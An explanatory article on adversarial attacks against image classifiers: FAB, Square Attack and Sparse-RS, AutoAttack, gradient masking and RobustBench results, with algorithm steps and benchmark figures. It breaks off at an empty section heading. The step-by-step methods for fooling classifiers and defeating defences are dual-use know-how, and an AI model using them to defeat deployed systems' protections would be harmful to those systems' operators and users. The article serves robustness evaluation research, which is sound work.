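# FAB, Square Attack and Sparse-RS: three adversarial attack algorithms from Matthias Hein's group

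## How attacks measure the robustness of a classifier

FAB, Square Attack and Sparse-RS are algorithms that search for adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed within set limits so that a classifier that labels the original correctly mislabels the changed version. Matthias Hein's machine learning group at the University of Tübingen published the algorithms between 2020 and 2022, working with colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne on Square Attack and Sparse-RS. Researchers mostly run such algorithms on their own or each other's models to learn how much an input can be changed before a classifier mislabels it.

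Images are the usual test case. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. A person would still see a ship in an altered photograph of a ship. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.00% under attack at 8/255.

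The threat model specifies what the attacker may know, what it may change and what it aims for. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong class. The threat model usually limits the size of the perturbation (the difference between the new input and the original), measured by an lp-norm. The l∞-norm is the largest absolute change to any element, the l2-norm is the Euclidean length, the l1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the l0-norm is the number of changed elements. ε (epsilon) is the largest perturbation size allowed.

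A value of ε is hard to interpret without its norm. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l∞ norm of 8/255 but an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in RobustBench's l2 ranking.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Lower means a stronger attack.

### Why the measured number is an upper bound

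A successful attack shows that a classifier is not robust at a given input, because it produces an altered image that the classifier gets wrong. A failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is robust there, since another search might have succeeded. The robust accuracy measured by an attack can therefore be too high but never too low.

Computing a classifier's true robustness is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time as networks grow. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, that this holds even for networks with a single layer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, the paper that introduced FAB, add that exact methods exist for networks built from simple piecewise linear units, but require too much computation for large networks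 with normal training.

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certified methods prove a lower bound. The two bounds are occasionally close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a classifier of handwritten digits whose makers had proved it robust on at least 93.32% of the test set. Its accuracy under attack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 points apart. Such cases are rare, and certified bounds are often far too low, especially for models not trained for certification. Without a tight lower bound, a high robust accuracy doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026).

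An attack can either fix ε and search for any error inside the allowed region, or search for the smallest change that causes an error. The second problem is harder, but a single run gives the robust accuracy at every ε, which is the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose smallest known adversarial change is larger than ε. An attack of the first type has to be rerun for each new ε.

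Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack can use the model's weights and gradients. A score-based black-box attack sees only the scores that the model gives each class, and its efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes, where each query evaluates the model on one input. A researcher who tests a model in-house has white-box access, which provides more information, but the gradients can be misleading.

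### PGD and gradient masking

The standard white-box attack is PGD, or projected gradient descent. It starts from the original picture, or from a random point near it, and repeats one update. In the l∞ case this is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ) )

Here L is a loss, a number that rises as the model does worse on the correct class. Its gradient ∇L gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction that increases the loss. The attack keeps only the sign, so each value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step size η. P then returns the result to the allowed region by clipping every value to within ε of its original and between 0 and 1.

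The usual choice for L is the cross-entropy loss. Take ten classes and give the correct one the number 1. The network produces ten logits, z₁ to z₁₀, which are its raw class scores, and turns them into probabilities p₁ to p₁₀ by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. The loss is −log p₁, and its gradient is

∇L = (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + … + p₁₀∇z₁₀

When the model is very confident, p₁ is close to 1, so p₁ − 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, and so is every term of the sum. The gradient is still nonzero in exact arithmetic, but a computer's finite precision rounds it to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged (xₖ₊₁ = xₖ), and the evaluator counts it as robust.

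Rescaling the logits is enough to cause this. Suppose the correct class leads each of the nine others by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of about 0.94. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decision on any input, so exactly the same adversarial examples exist. But the lead is now 500, and each wrong class has a probability of around 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision because the smallest positive number it can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

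Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence, a CIFAR-10 network from 2019. When they ran 100 iterations of PGD on it, the gradient was zero for almost every value of the picture. The attack worked once they divided the logits by a constant, with no other change. A gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss left the model at 79.67% robust accuracy, close to its 81.30% accuracy on clean pictures, while a combination of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

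This is called gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Saturated probabilities are one cause. Another is rounding the inputs, which makes the gradients zero nearly everywhere. Discontinuities in the model can also cause it, because the gradients are then of little use for predicting the model's output a short distance away.

### Where the three algorithms came from

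Francesco Croce and Hein presented FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, at ICML 2020. It is a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change in the l1-, l2- or l∞-norm. Earlier fast attacks with the same aim returned larger changes than necessary, and some of the better attacks worked for only one norm. Croce and Hein also wanted to eliminate the step size, which PGD users may have to tune for each new network. They proved that multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change FAB's result.

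Square Attack, by Maksym Andriushchenko, Croce, Nicolas Flammarion and Hein, appeared at the computer vision conference ECCV in the same year. It is a score-based black-box attack that uses random search, proposing random changes and keeping only those that improve the objective. It neither computes nor estimates a gradient, so masked gradients do not affect it. Its designers also aimed to keep the number of queries low.

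Croce, Andriushchenko, Naman Singh, Flammarion and Hein published Sparse-RS at the AAAI conference in 2022. It extends random search to perturbations that change only a few pixels, a patch or a frame. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) includes it as the black-box part of a test suite for such sparse perturbations.

### AutoAttack

Most people who run FAB or Square Attack do so through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes both. Croce and Hein presented it at ICML 2020 as a minimal test for any new defence. Its settings are the same for every model, dataset and norm, so users have nothing to tune.

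| Component | Access | Goal of the search | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | white-box | any error within ε | one run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with DLR loss, targeted | white-box | a chosen wrong class within ε | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
| FAB, targeted | white-box | the smallest change that causes an error | 100 iterations for each of 9 target classes |
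| Square Attack | score-based black-box | any error within ε | one run of 5,000 queries |

The nine target classes are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original input. On CIFAR-10 that is all of them.

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points, which for 100 iterations fall at 22, 41, 57, 70 and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since then. The search therefore covers a wide area at first and becomes more local as the step size shrinks.

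The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss deals with the masking described above. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. DLR is the negative of the margin, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both the margin and the gap by 100, so the loss doesn't change. The targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with the chosen target class and adjusts the divisor slightly.

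On 43 models with l∞ defences, the best-performing fixed-step version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the DLR loss, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

AutoAttack then applies a worst-case rule, counting an input as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. This reduces the risk of overestimating robustness when one attack fails badly. On one defence from 2020, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy, while the ensemble left 0.00%. The rule also helps when no attack fails badly, because attacks that break similar numbers of images often break different ones. On another model, the best single attack left 31.19% robust accuracy, and all four together left 29.35%.

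Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and compared the robust accuracy it measured with the figures the models' developers had reported. AutoAttack found a lower value for all but one model. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of those. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 iterations each. These results strongly suggest that researchers had been testing their own defences too leniently. Several defences whose developers had claimed record robustness were weaker than plain adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) from 2018.

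### RobustBench and the position in 2026

RobustBench is a running leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. It fixes ε at 8/255 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for l∞ on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues admit only models that generally have non-zero gradients, behave deterministically and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because no standard attack works reliably on other models.

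AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the white-box attacks achieved, since a black-box attack should not do better than attacks that have access to the gradients. The leaderboard also has a separate column for the best known value, in case a tailored attack does better than AutoAttack.

That column may affect which model ranks first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 186 robust models in the leaderboard's four rankings, 98 of them in the l∞ ranking for CIFAR-10. It lists MeanSparse as the most robust model in that ranking, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10%, second to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues at 73.71%. Their list seems to give the best known values, as it does for older entries where the two columns differ. If so, another attack has lowered MeanSparse's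 accuracy by about two points and moved it to second place.

In March 2026, *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger failure of AutoAttack. The paper examined a defence that gives every real class a second, "dummy" output and trains the network to assign adversarial examples to these dummies. When the network picks a dummy, the defence converts it back to the real class. AutoAttack tries to push the correct class below any other output. The easiest output to raise is the correct class's own dummy, so the search ends on an image that the model still classifies correctly. AutoAttack measured the defence's robust accuracy at 58.61%, but an attack that pushes down the correct class and its dummy together reduced it to 29.52%. The defence does not obviously break RobustBench's entry rules.

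Other work tries to reduce the computation needed to measure robustness. Scionis and colleagues assembled ensembles of smallest-change attacks that matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences in the l2-norm, using 4,000 passes through the model per input where AutoAttack used up to 7,566. They also found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on ε. In the l2-norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places when ε changed. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents an untargeted variant of APGD that needs less computation than the targeted one and is almost as effective. Plain PGD may be enough for broad surveys. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 ImageNet models with PGD and a single-step gradient attack, and reached very similar conclusions with AutoAttack.

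*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the benchmark that many consider the most reliable. Researchers short of computing time run a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, used the two APGD attacks and Square Attack on a quarter of the test images, without FAB, and reported accuracies about half a percentage point above those on the leaderboard.

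## The FAB attack and the smallest change that alters a decision

FAB is the only attack in AutoAttack that searches for the smallest change that makes a classifier err. For an original input o, it tries to solve this problem:

minimise ‖x − o‖ₚ such that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one at x, and every value of x lies between 0 and 1

The norm can be l1, l2 or l∞. If the classifier were linear, the boundary between two classes would be flat (a hyperplane), and a formula would give the closest point on it. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so FAB replaces the boundary with a flat approximation, moves to that approximation, and makes a new one from the point it has reached.

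DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, uses the same idea. It is very fast, but it only searches for the boundary and has no mechanism for staying close to the original input, so its changes are often larger than necessary. Croce and Hein designed FAB to fix this.

### One step towards the boundary

For a given wrong class, let g(x) be the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct class. The gap g is negative while the correct class leads and zero on the boundary between the two. At the current point xₖ, FAB computes g and its gradient w, and approximates the boundary by the hyperplane

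g(xₖ) + w · (x − xₖ) = 0

Every wrong class has its own hyperplane, and FAB picks the nearest. The distance from xₖ to a hyperplane is

|g(xₖ)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

so the gradient is measured in the l2-norm for l2 attacks, in the l1-norm for l∞ attacks and in the l∞-norm for l1 attacks. Up to this point DeepFool does the same.

FAB then projects xₖ onto the chosen hyperplane by finding the closest point there whose values all lie between 0 and 1. DeepFool ignores these limits when it projects and clips the result afterwards, which can leave the result short of the boundary. For example, in an image with only two values, a and b, the current point might be (0.9, 0.3) and the boundary 4a + 3b = 5.5. The plain l2 projection is (1.06, 0.42), which clipping changes to (1, 0.42), where 4a + 3b is only 5.26. FAB's projection is (1, 0.5), which lies on the boundary. Computing FAB's projection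 takes about as long as sorting the pixel values. If the hyperplane lies entirely outside the limits, FAB moves to the allowed corner nearest to the hyperplane.

The main difference from DeepFool is a second projection. FAB also projects the original input o onto the same hyperplane, and then mixes the two results. Let δ be the step from xₖ to its projection, and δ₀ the step from o to its projection. The weight of the second projection is

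α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), α_max )

and the new point is

xₖ₊₁ = clip( (1 − α)(xₖ + ηδ) + α(o + ηδ₀) )

With α = 0 the search, like DeepFool, would drift along the boundary without taking its starting point into account. A large α is also a problem, because the flat approximation comes from the gradient at xₖ and holds only nearby, while o may be far away. The formula therefore makes α small when xₖ is close to the boundary, and α_max caps it at 0.1 for small images and 0.05 for large ones.

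The factor η lengthens both steps slightly so that the new point lands just beyond the boundary. Croce and Hein use η = 1.05 for small images and 1.3 for large ones. DeepFool overshoots similarly.

In an example l2 step with η = 1, the original input is (0.2, 0.2), earlier steps have moved the search to (0.6, 0.5), and the decision boundary is 3a + 4b = 4.3.

- The current point is 0.10 from the boundary, and its projection is (0.66, 0.58).
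- The original is 0.58 from the boundary, and its projection is (0.548, 0.664).
- The formula gives α = 0.10 / 0.68 = 0.147, which the cap reduces to 0.1.
- The new point is 0.9 × (0.66, 0.58) + 0.1 × (0.548, 0.664) = (0.649, 0.588).

This point lies 0.594 from the original. Without the second projection the distance would be 0.597, and the smallest possible distance is 0.58. The gain from one step is small, but FAB repeats the step many times.

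### What happens after a success

DeepFool stops as soon as it finds a misclassified point. FAB records the point if it is the closest so far, and then moves back towards the original:

x ← (1 − β)o + βx, with β = 0.9

The step back removes a tenth of the change and usually returns the search to near the boundary, where it starts again. FAB thus follows the boundary as it approaches the original. With η = 1.05, the step in the example crosses the boundary 0.601 from the original. After the step back, the next crossing is at 0.594.

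The procedure described above is deterministic, so repeating it from the same start would give the same result. FAB therefore begins each restart at a random point half as far from the original as the best adversarial example found so far.

At the end FAB refines its best result. The line from the best adversarial example x′ back to the original o must cross the boundary somewhere, because g is positive at x′ and negative at o. If g changed at a constant rate along the line, the crossing would be at

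x* = x′ − g(x′) / (g(x′) − g(o)) · (x′ − o)

If g is 1 at x′ and −3 at o, for example, x* lies a quarter of the way back. The formula in Croce and Hein's paper has a plus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint, because with these numbers the denominator would be −2 and the point would move further from the original. Since g does not change at a constant rate, FAB evaluates the model at x* and repeats the calculation on the part of the line that still contains the crossing. It does this three times, which takes three forward passes.

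Croce and Hein tested the additions separately on an adversarially trained digit classifier. The second projection improved on DeepFool even without the step back. With the step back, omitting the second projection gave worse results for the same number of restarts. On this model, DeepFool's successful changes averaged 0.508 in the l∞-norm and FAB's averaged 0.326. In the l2-norm, the averages were 4.95 and 1.12.

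### Why rescaling the logits has no effect

Multiplying all logits of a model by 100 also multiplies the gap g and its gradient w by 100. The hyperplane doesn't move, because both terms of its equation grow by the same factor. The factor also cancels in the distance formula and the final search. All other steps depend only on geometry, so FAB visits exactly the same points. Adding the same constant to all logits has no effect either, since g is a difference of logits.

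FAB also never converts logits into probabilities, so it avoids the exponentials that make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero when a model is very confident.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the benefit on a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues (2020) had trained with a new loss function and without adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, using PGD on their own loss because PGD on the cross-entropy loss was a much weaker attack.

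| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD, original logits | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | none | 0.3% |

The network has practically no robustness. PGD can show this too, but only if the user knows to rescale the logits and then tries a larger step size. FAB needed neither adjustment. It is no longer unique in this, because APGD with the DLR loss is also unaffected by the scale of the logits and reduced the same network's accuracy to 0.00%.

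Scale invariance removes only one cause of gradient masking. If the gradients of the logits are misleading, FAB's hyperplanes are misleading too. Targeted FAB found no adversarial examples against a defence with this property by Xiao and colleagues.

### The comparison with other attacks

Croce and Hein's main experiment used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. For each dataset they attacked one network trained normally, one trained adversarially in l∞ and one trained adversarially in l2. They measured robust accuracy at five values of ε per model and norm, on 500 or 1,000 images.

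On the two smaller datasets, FAB and PGD each had 100 restarts. A FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while a PGD iteration takes one of each, so FAB ran for 100 iterations and PGD for 150. Croce and Hein also chose PGD's step size for each norm by trying six values on these kinds of models, which favoured PGD. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 30 combinations of model and ε in each norm.

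| Norm | FAB, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 45.47% | 46.18% | 46.07% | 58.81% (DeepFool) |
| l2 | 35.57% | 36.41% | 44.94% | 36.97% (Linear Region Attack) |
| l1 | 29.46% | 33.26% | 49.51% | 35.79% (Elastic-net Attack) |

FAB had the best average in every norm, and the next-best attack was different in each. But much of FAB's lead in l2 and l1 comes from one model, the MNIST network with l∞ adversarial training, which masks its gradients when the attacker uses another norm. At an l2 limit of 2, PGD reduced this network's accuracy to 57.8%, while FAB reduced it to 0.2%. Without this network, FAB's lead over the next-best attack shrinks to 0.7 points in l2 and 0.5 points in l1.

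FAB also had its worst result on the same network. At an l∞ limit of 0.325, it left 81.3% robust accuracy, while the best competing attack left 64.2%. So FAB could still badly overestimate robustness in the norm researchers use most.

On Restricted ImageNet, with at most 10 restarts, PGD was slightly better than FAB in l∞ (26.91% against 27.83%) and l2 (31.75% against 33.24%). FAB was better in l1 (38.12% against 40.64%).

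FAB was faster than PGD when testing all five values of ε. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, it took 12,093 seconds with 100 restarts and 1,209 seconds with 10. PGD needed a separate run for each ε, which took 31,900 seconds in total for l∞ or l2 and 70,110 seconds for l1. For a single ε, FAB with 100 restarts may lose this advantage, since a fifth of PGD's total for l∞ or l2 is about 6,400 seconds.

### Many classes, and FAB's record in AutoAttack

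In every iteration, FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit to find the nearest hyperplane. For CIFAR-10, this means 10 gradients of 3,072 numbers each per image. For ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and a usual image size of 224 by 224 pixels, it means about 150 million numbers per image.

The targeted version avoids this by fixing one wrong class in advance and always projecting onto the boundary between that class and the correct one. This takes a single gradient however many classes there are. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification counts as a success. Further runs target the wrong classes with the next-highest scores.

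The targeted version needs less computation and is often stronger too. In their AutoAttack study, Croce and Hein compared the targeted version, using nine target classes, with five restarts of the untargeted version. The targeted version lowered robust accuracy more on 29 of 32 CIFAR-10 models, by up to 4.71 percentage points. On MNIST, the untargeted version was stronger on eight of nine models. AutoAttack uses the targeted version throughout.

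Targeted FAB, run alone, gave a robust accuracy below the developers' reported figure on 39 of the 49 deterministic models. Its result was within one percentage point of targeted APGD's on 33 models, and it was the best of the four attacks on five. In its worst case, the robust accuracy it found was 59 points higher than the best attack's.

In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein wrote that FAB had mostly done best in the AutoAttack study, especially compared with versions of PGD. The published AutoAttack results do not support this, as targeted APGD did better on most models. The remark does hold for the untargeted attacks, where FAB beat APGD with the DLR loss on 31 of the 32 CIFAR-10 models. FAB lost this lead once APGD also targeted nine classes in turn.

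FAB helps the ensemble only when it breaks images that the other attacks miss, and there are often very few of these. On all six models with l2 defences, robust accuracy under AutoAttack equals that under targeted APGD alone to the last printed digit, so FAB added nothing measurable. On 13 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255 in l∞, adding FAB and the other two attacks to targeted APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points. An evaluator who is short of computing time can reasonably drop FAB, but risks overestimating the robustness of unusual defences. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 2.4 points lower under FAB than under targeted APGD.

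FAB is also unsuitable for randomised defences, whose output varies from one run to the next on the same input. FAB returns points on or just beyond the decision boundary, so a slight shift in the classifier can restore the correct label. An attack that looks for any error within ε can go further past the boundary, which leaves a margin for such shifts. On one randomised model at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy was 63.07% under FAB and 11.69% under APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test such defences.

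### FAB's rank among newer attacks

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored the attacks on whole robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against ε. It built an ideal attack's curve from the smallest change that any attack had found for each image. An attack that matches this curve scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within the range of ε scores zero.

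FAB is not in the top five for any norm. In l∞, it misses the top five because of its result on one network. The original FAB code scored between 95.4% and 98.1% on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, where DeepFool scored between 27.0% and 79.5%, but it scored 0.8% on the fifth, the defence by Xiao and colleagues. FAB eventually fooled that network on 97.4% of the images, but with far larger changes than necessary. Its average across the five networks is about 78%, well below the fifth-ranked attack's 90.8%. Its average of 97% on the other four would put it fourth. FAB is weaker in l1, where it scored between 71% and 89% on those four networks.

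The limit on passes also put FAB at a disadvantage, since its untargeted version needs many gradients per iteration. On the undefended network, FAB used 317 forward and 1,573 backward passes, while APGD used 958 forward and 938 backward.

APGD led in l∞ even though it was designed for a fixed ε. Cinà and colleagues ran it ten times per image, doubling or halving ε until they had bracketed the smallest successful value, then narrowing the interval. FAB minimises the change directly, but an attack can find small changes without doing so.

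The case for measuring the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε has grown stronger. AutoAttack makes little use of FAB's main advantage, because it checks only whether the change is within ε and does not report its size. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues showed that the ranking of two networks can depend on the ε chosen. At the usual l2 limit of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and one by Maini and colleagues had 58.9%. The Maini network does better at larger limits, and it scores slightly higher, 60.4 to 59.5, on an index that summarises the whole curve.

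Smallest-change attacks also let an evaluator reject a weak defence early. More computation can only find smaller changes, so a model's measured robust accuracy at any ε can never rise. If a quick test already shows a new defence to be less robust than an established one at every ε, the evaluator can stop testing it.

The case is weaker for l∞. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences whose ranking reversed beyond the usual l∞ limit. At that limit, their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 5 of 13 defences and was 0.2 points worse on average. Over the whole curve, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13.

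Scionis and colleagues built these ensembles from seven attacks, which do not include FAB. The seven are other smallest-change attacks and a version of APGD that adjusts ε as it runs. All of them rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

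## Square Attack and random search on the model's scores

Square Attack is a form of random search, an optimisation method that Leonard Rastrigin introduced in 1963. The attack applies each random change to the best image found so far, so improvements accumulate.

The attack measures progress by the margin loss, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and stops once this loss is negative.

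Earlier score-based attacks mostly estimated the gradient from score differences between nearby images. This takes many queries when an image has 150,000 values, and masked gradients can make the estimates unreliable. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by not estimating gradients.

### The l∞ search step by step

The search starts by adding vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, to the image. For each stripe and colour channel, it picks +ε or −ε at random. Convolutional networks turned out to be particularly sensitive to such stripes. The attack then repeats five steps:

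1. Look up the current side length h in a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position for a square of h by h pixels.
3. For each colour channel, draw one random sign and add +2ε or −2ε to that channel throughout the square.
4. Clip every value to within ε of its original and between 0 and 1.
5. Query the model, and keep the new image only if its margin loss is lower than the best so far.

The step of 2ε lets the attack reverse an earlier change. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a value has gone from 0.50 to 0.55. Adding 0.10 gives 0.65, which clipping returns to 0.55, so nothing changes. Subtracting 0.10 gives 0.45, the opposite end of the allowed range. Except near 0 or 1, every value therefore always stays exactly ε above or below its original, as is usual in successful l∞ perturbations.

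The schedule depends on p, the share of the image that the first squares cover. The attack halves p eight times, and h is the whole number closest to √(p · w²) for an image w pixels wide. For a 224-pixel image with p = 0.05 and 10,000 queries, the side shrinks as follows:

| From query | 1 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side in pixels | 50 | 35 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

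The schedule stretches or shrinks in proportion to the query limit, so the first 1,000 steps of a 10,000-query run differ from a complete 1,000-query run. The initial p is the only parameter to set, and it matters little. On one ImageNet network, every value from 0.0125 to 0.4 gave a 0.0% failure rate with fewer than 140 queries on average.

### Moving the perturbation in l2

In the l2-norm, all values share one budget, so a larger change in one place requires a smaller change elsewhere. At each step, the attack picks two random windows of equal size, deletes the perturbation in the first and uses the freed budget in the second. Squared norms add up, so if two separate windows hold perturbations with norms of 0.3 and 0.4, the second window ends with a norm of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The total norm is exactly ε before clipping, and the next step uses any budget left over after clipping.

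The attack combines the old perturbation in the remaining window with a new pattern, which has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. Successful l2 perturbations tend to be concentrated in this way. The search starts from a 5-by-5 grid of such patterns.

### Why squares work

The first layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A filter's output can change most when the attacker has changed every pixel that the filter covers. If the attacker changes 36 pixels and the filter is 3×3, a 6×6 square contains 4 × 4 = 16 full filter positions, a 4×9 rectangle contains 14, and a 3×12 rectangle contains 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that the shape closest to a square always contains the most.

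This argument covers only the first layer and can't be the whole explanation, because Square Attack also works on vision transformers, which cut the image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), Square Attack fooled an undefended transformer on 97.90% of images within 1,000 queries each.

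Using one sign per channel also helps, because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. If all 100 pixels of a 10×10 square have the same gradient, shifting them together has 100 times the effect of shifting one. With independent signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is only about 8 times that of shifting one pixel. A shift in the wrong direction wastes only one query, since the attack discards it.

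Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images and ε = 0.05. Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%, so they differed only in the number of queries they needed.

| Changed region | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered pixels | one per value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
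| square | one per value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | random | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

The paper also has a convergence proof, but it covers the variant with a separate sign for every value, which needed 153 queries. The proof assumes a smooth objective and no limit on the perturbation, and it guarantees only that the search approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which might not be an adversarial example. A condition of the proof fails when each channel has a single sign. For example, if the gradient alternates between +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, its values in any 2×2 square cancel, so an update of that size has no first-order effect.

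### Query counts on ImageNet

The main l∞ test used 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, a 2020 attack, came closest to Square Attack in average queries. It also sets values to +ε or −ε, but flips them on a fixed grid that it gradually refines.

| Network | Failure rate, Square Attack | Failure rate, SignHunter | Average queries, Square Attack | Average queries, SignHunter |
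|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 197 | 471 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 73 | 129 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31 | 95 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images it broke.

These averages include only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on the hard images can seem more efficient than it is. This happened in the l2 test on Inception v3. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA, an earlier random-search attack, averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where all the compared attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

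Targeted attacks need many more queries. On Inception v3, the l∞ version always reached a randomly chosen class within 100,000 queries, but took 4,584 on average. The targeted l2 version failed on 33.5% of images, compared with 25.5% for SimBA and 24.5% for Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients. For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss on the target class. They suspected that with 1,000 classes, the highest-scoring class other than the target keeps changing, so successive updates undo each other.

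### Tests on models with masked gradients

Square Attack also works on the type of l∞-trained MNIST network whose masked gradients hindered PGD in the FAB tests. On one such network from Madry and colleagues, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy at an l2 limit of 2.5, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%.

SignHunter left 94.9% robust accuracy, so avoiding gradients was not enough by itself. Its l2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, here 2.5/28, or about 0.09, and the network had learned to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Square Attack can concentrate its changes on fewer pixels. At a limit of 2, however, it left 16.7% robust accuracy, far more than FAB had left on a similar network.

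Square Attack instead outperformed targeted APGD and FAB on the CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

Square Attack can also replace many PGD restarts. Logit squeezing, a 2018 defence that penalises large logits, kept 70.6% robust accuracy on MNIST under one PGD run and 5.0% under 10,000 restarts. A single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries left 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack was slightly weaker than PGD with 100 restarts, leaving 7.2% robust accuracy compared with 1.7%.

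### Square Attack within AutoAttack

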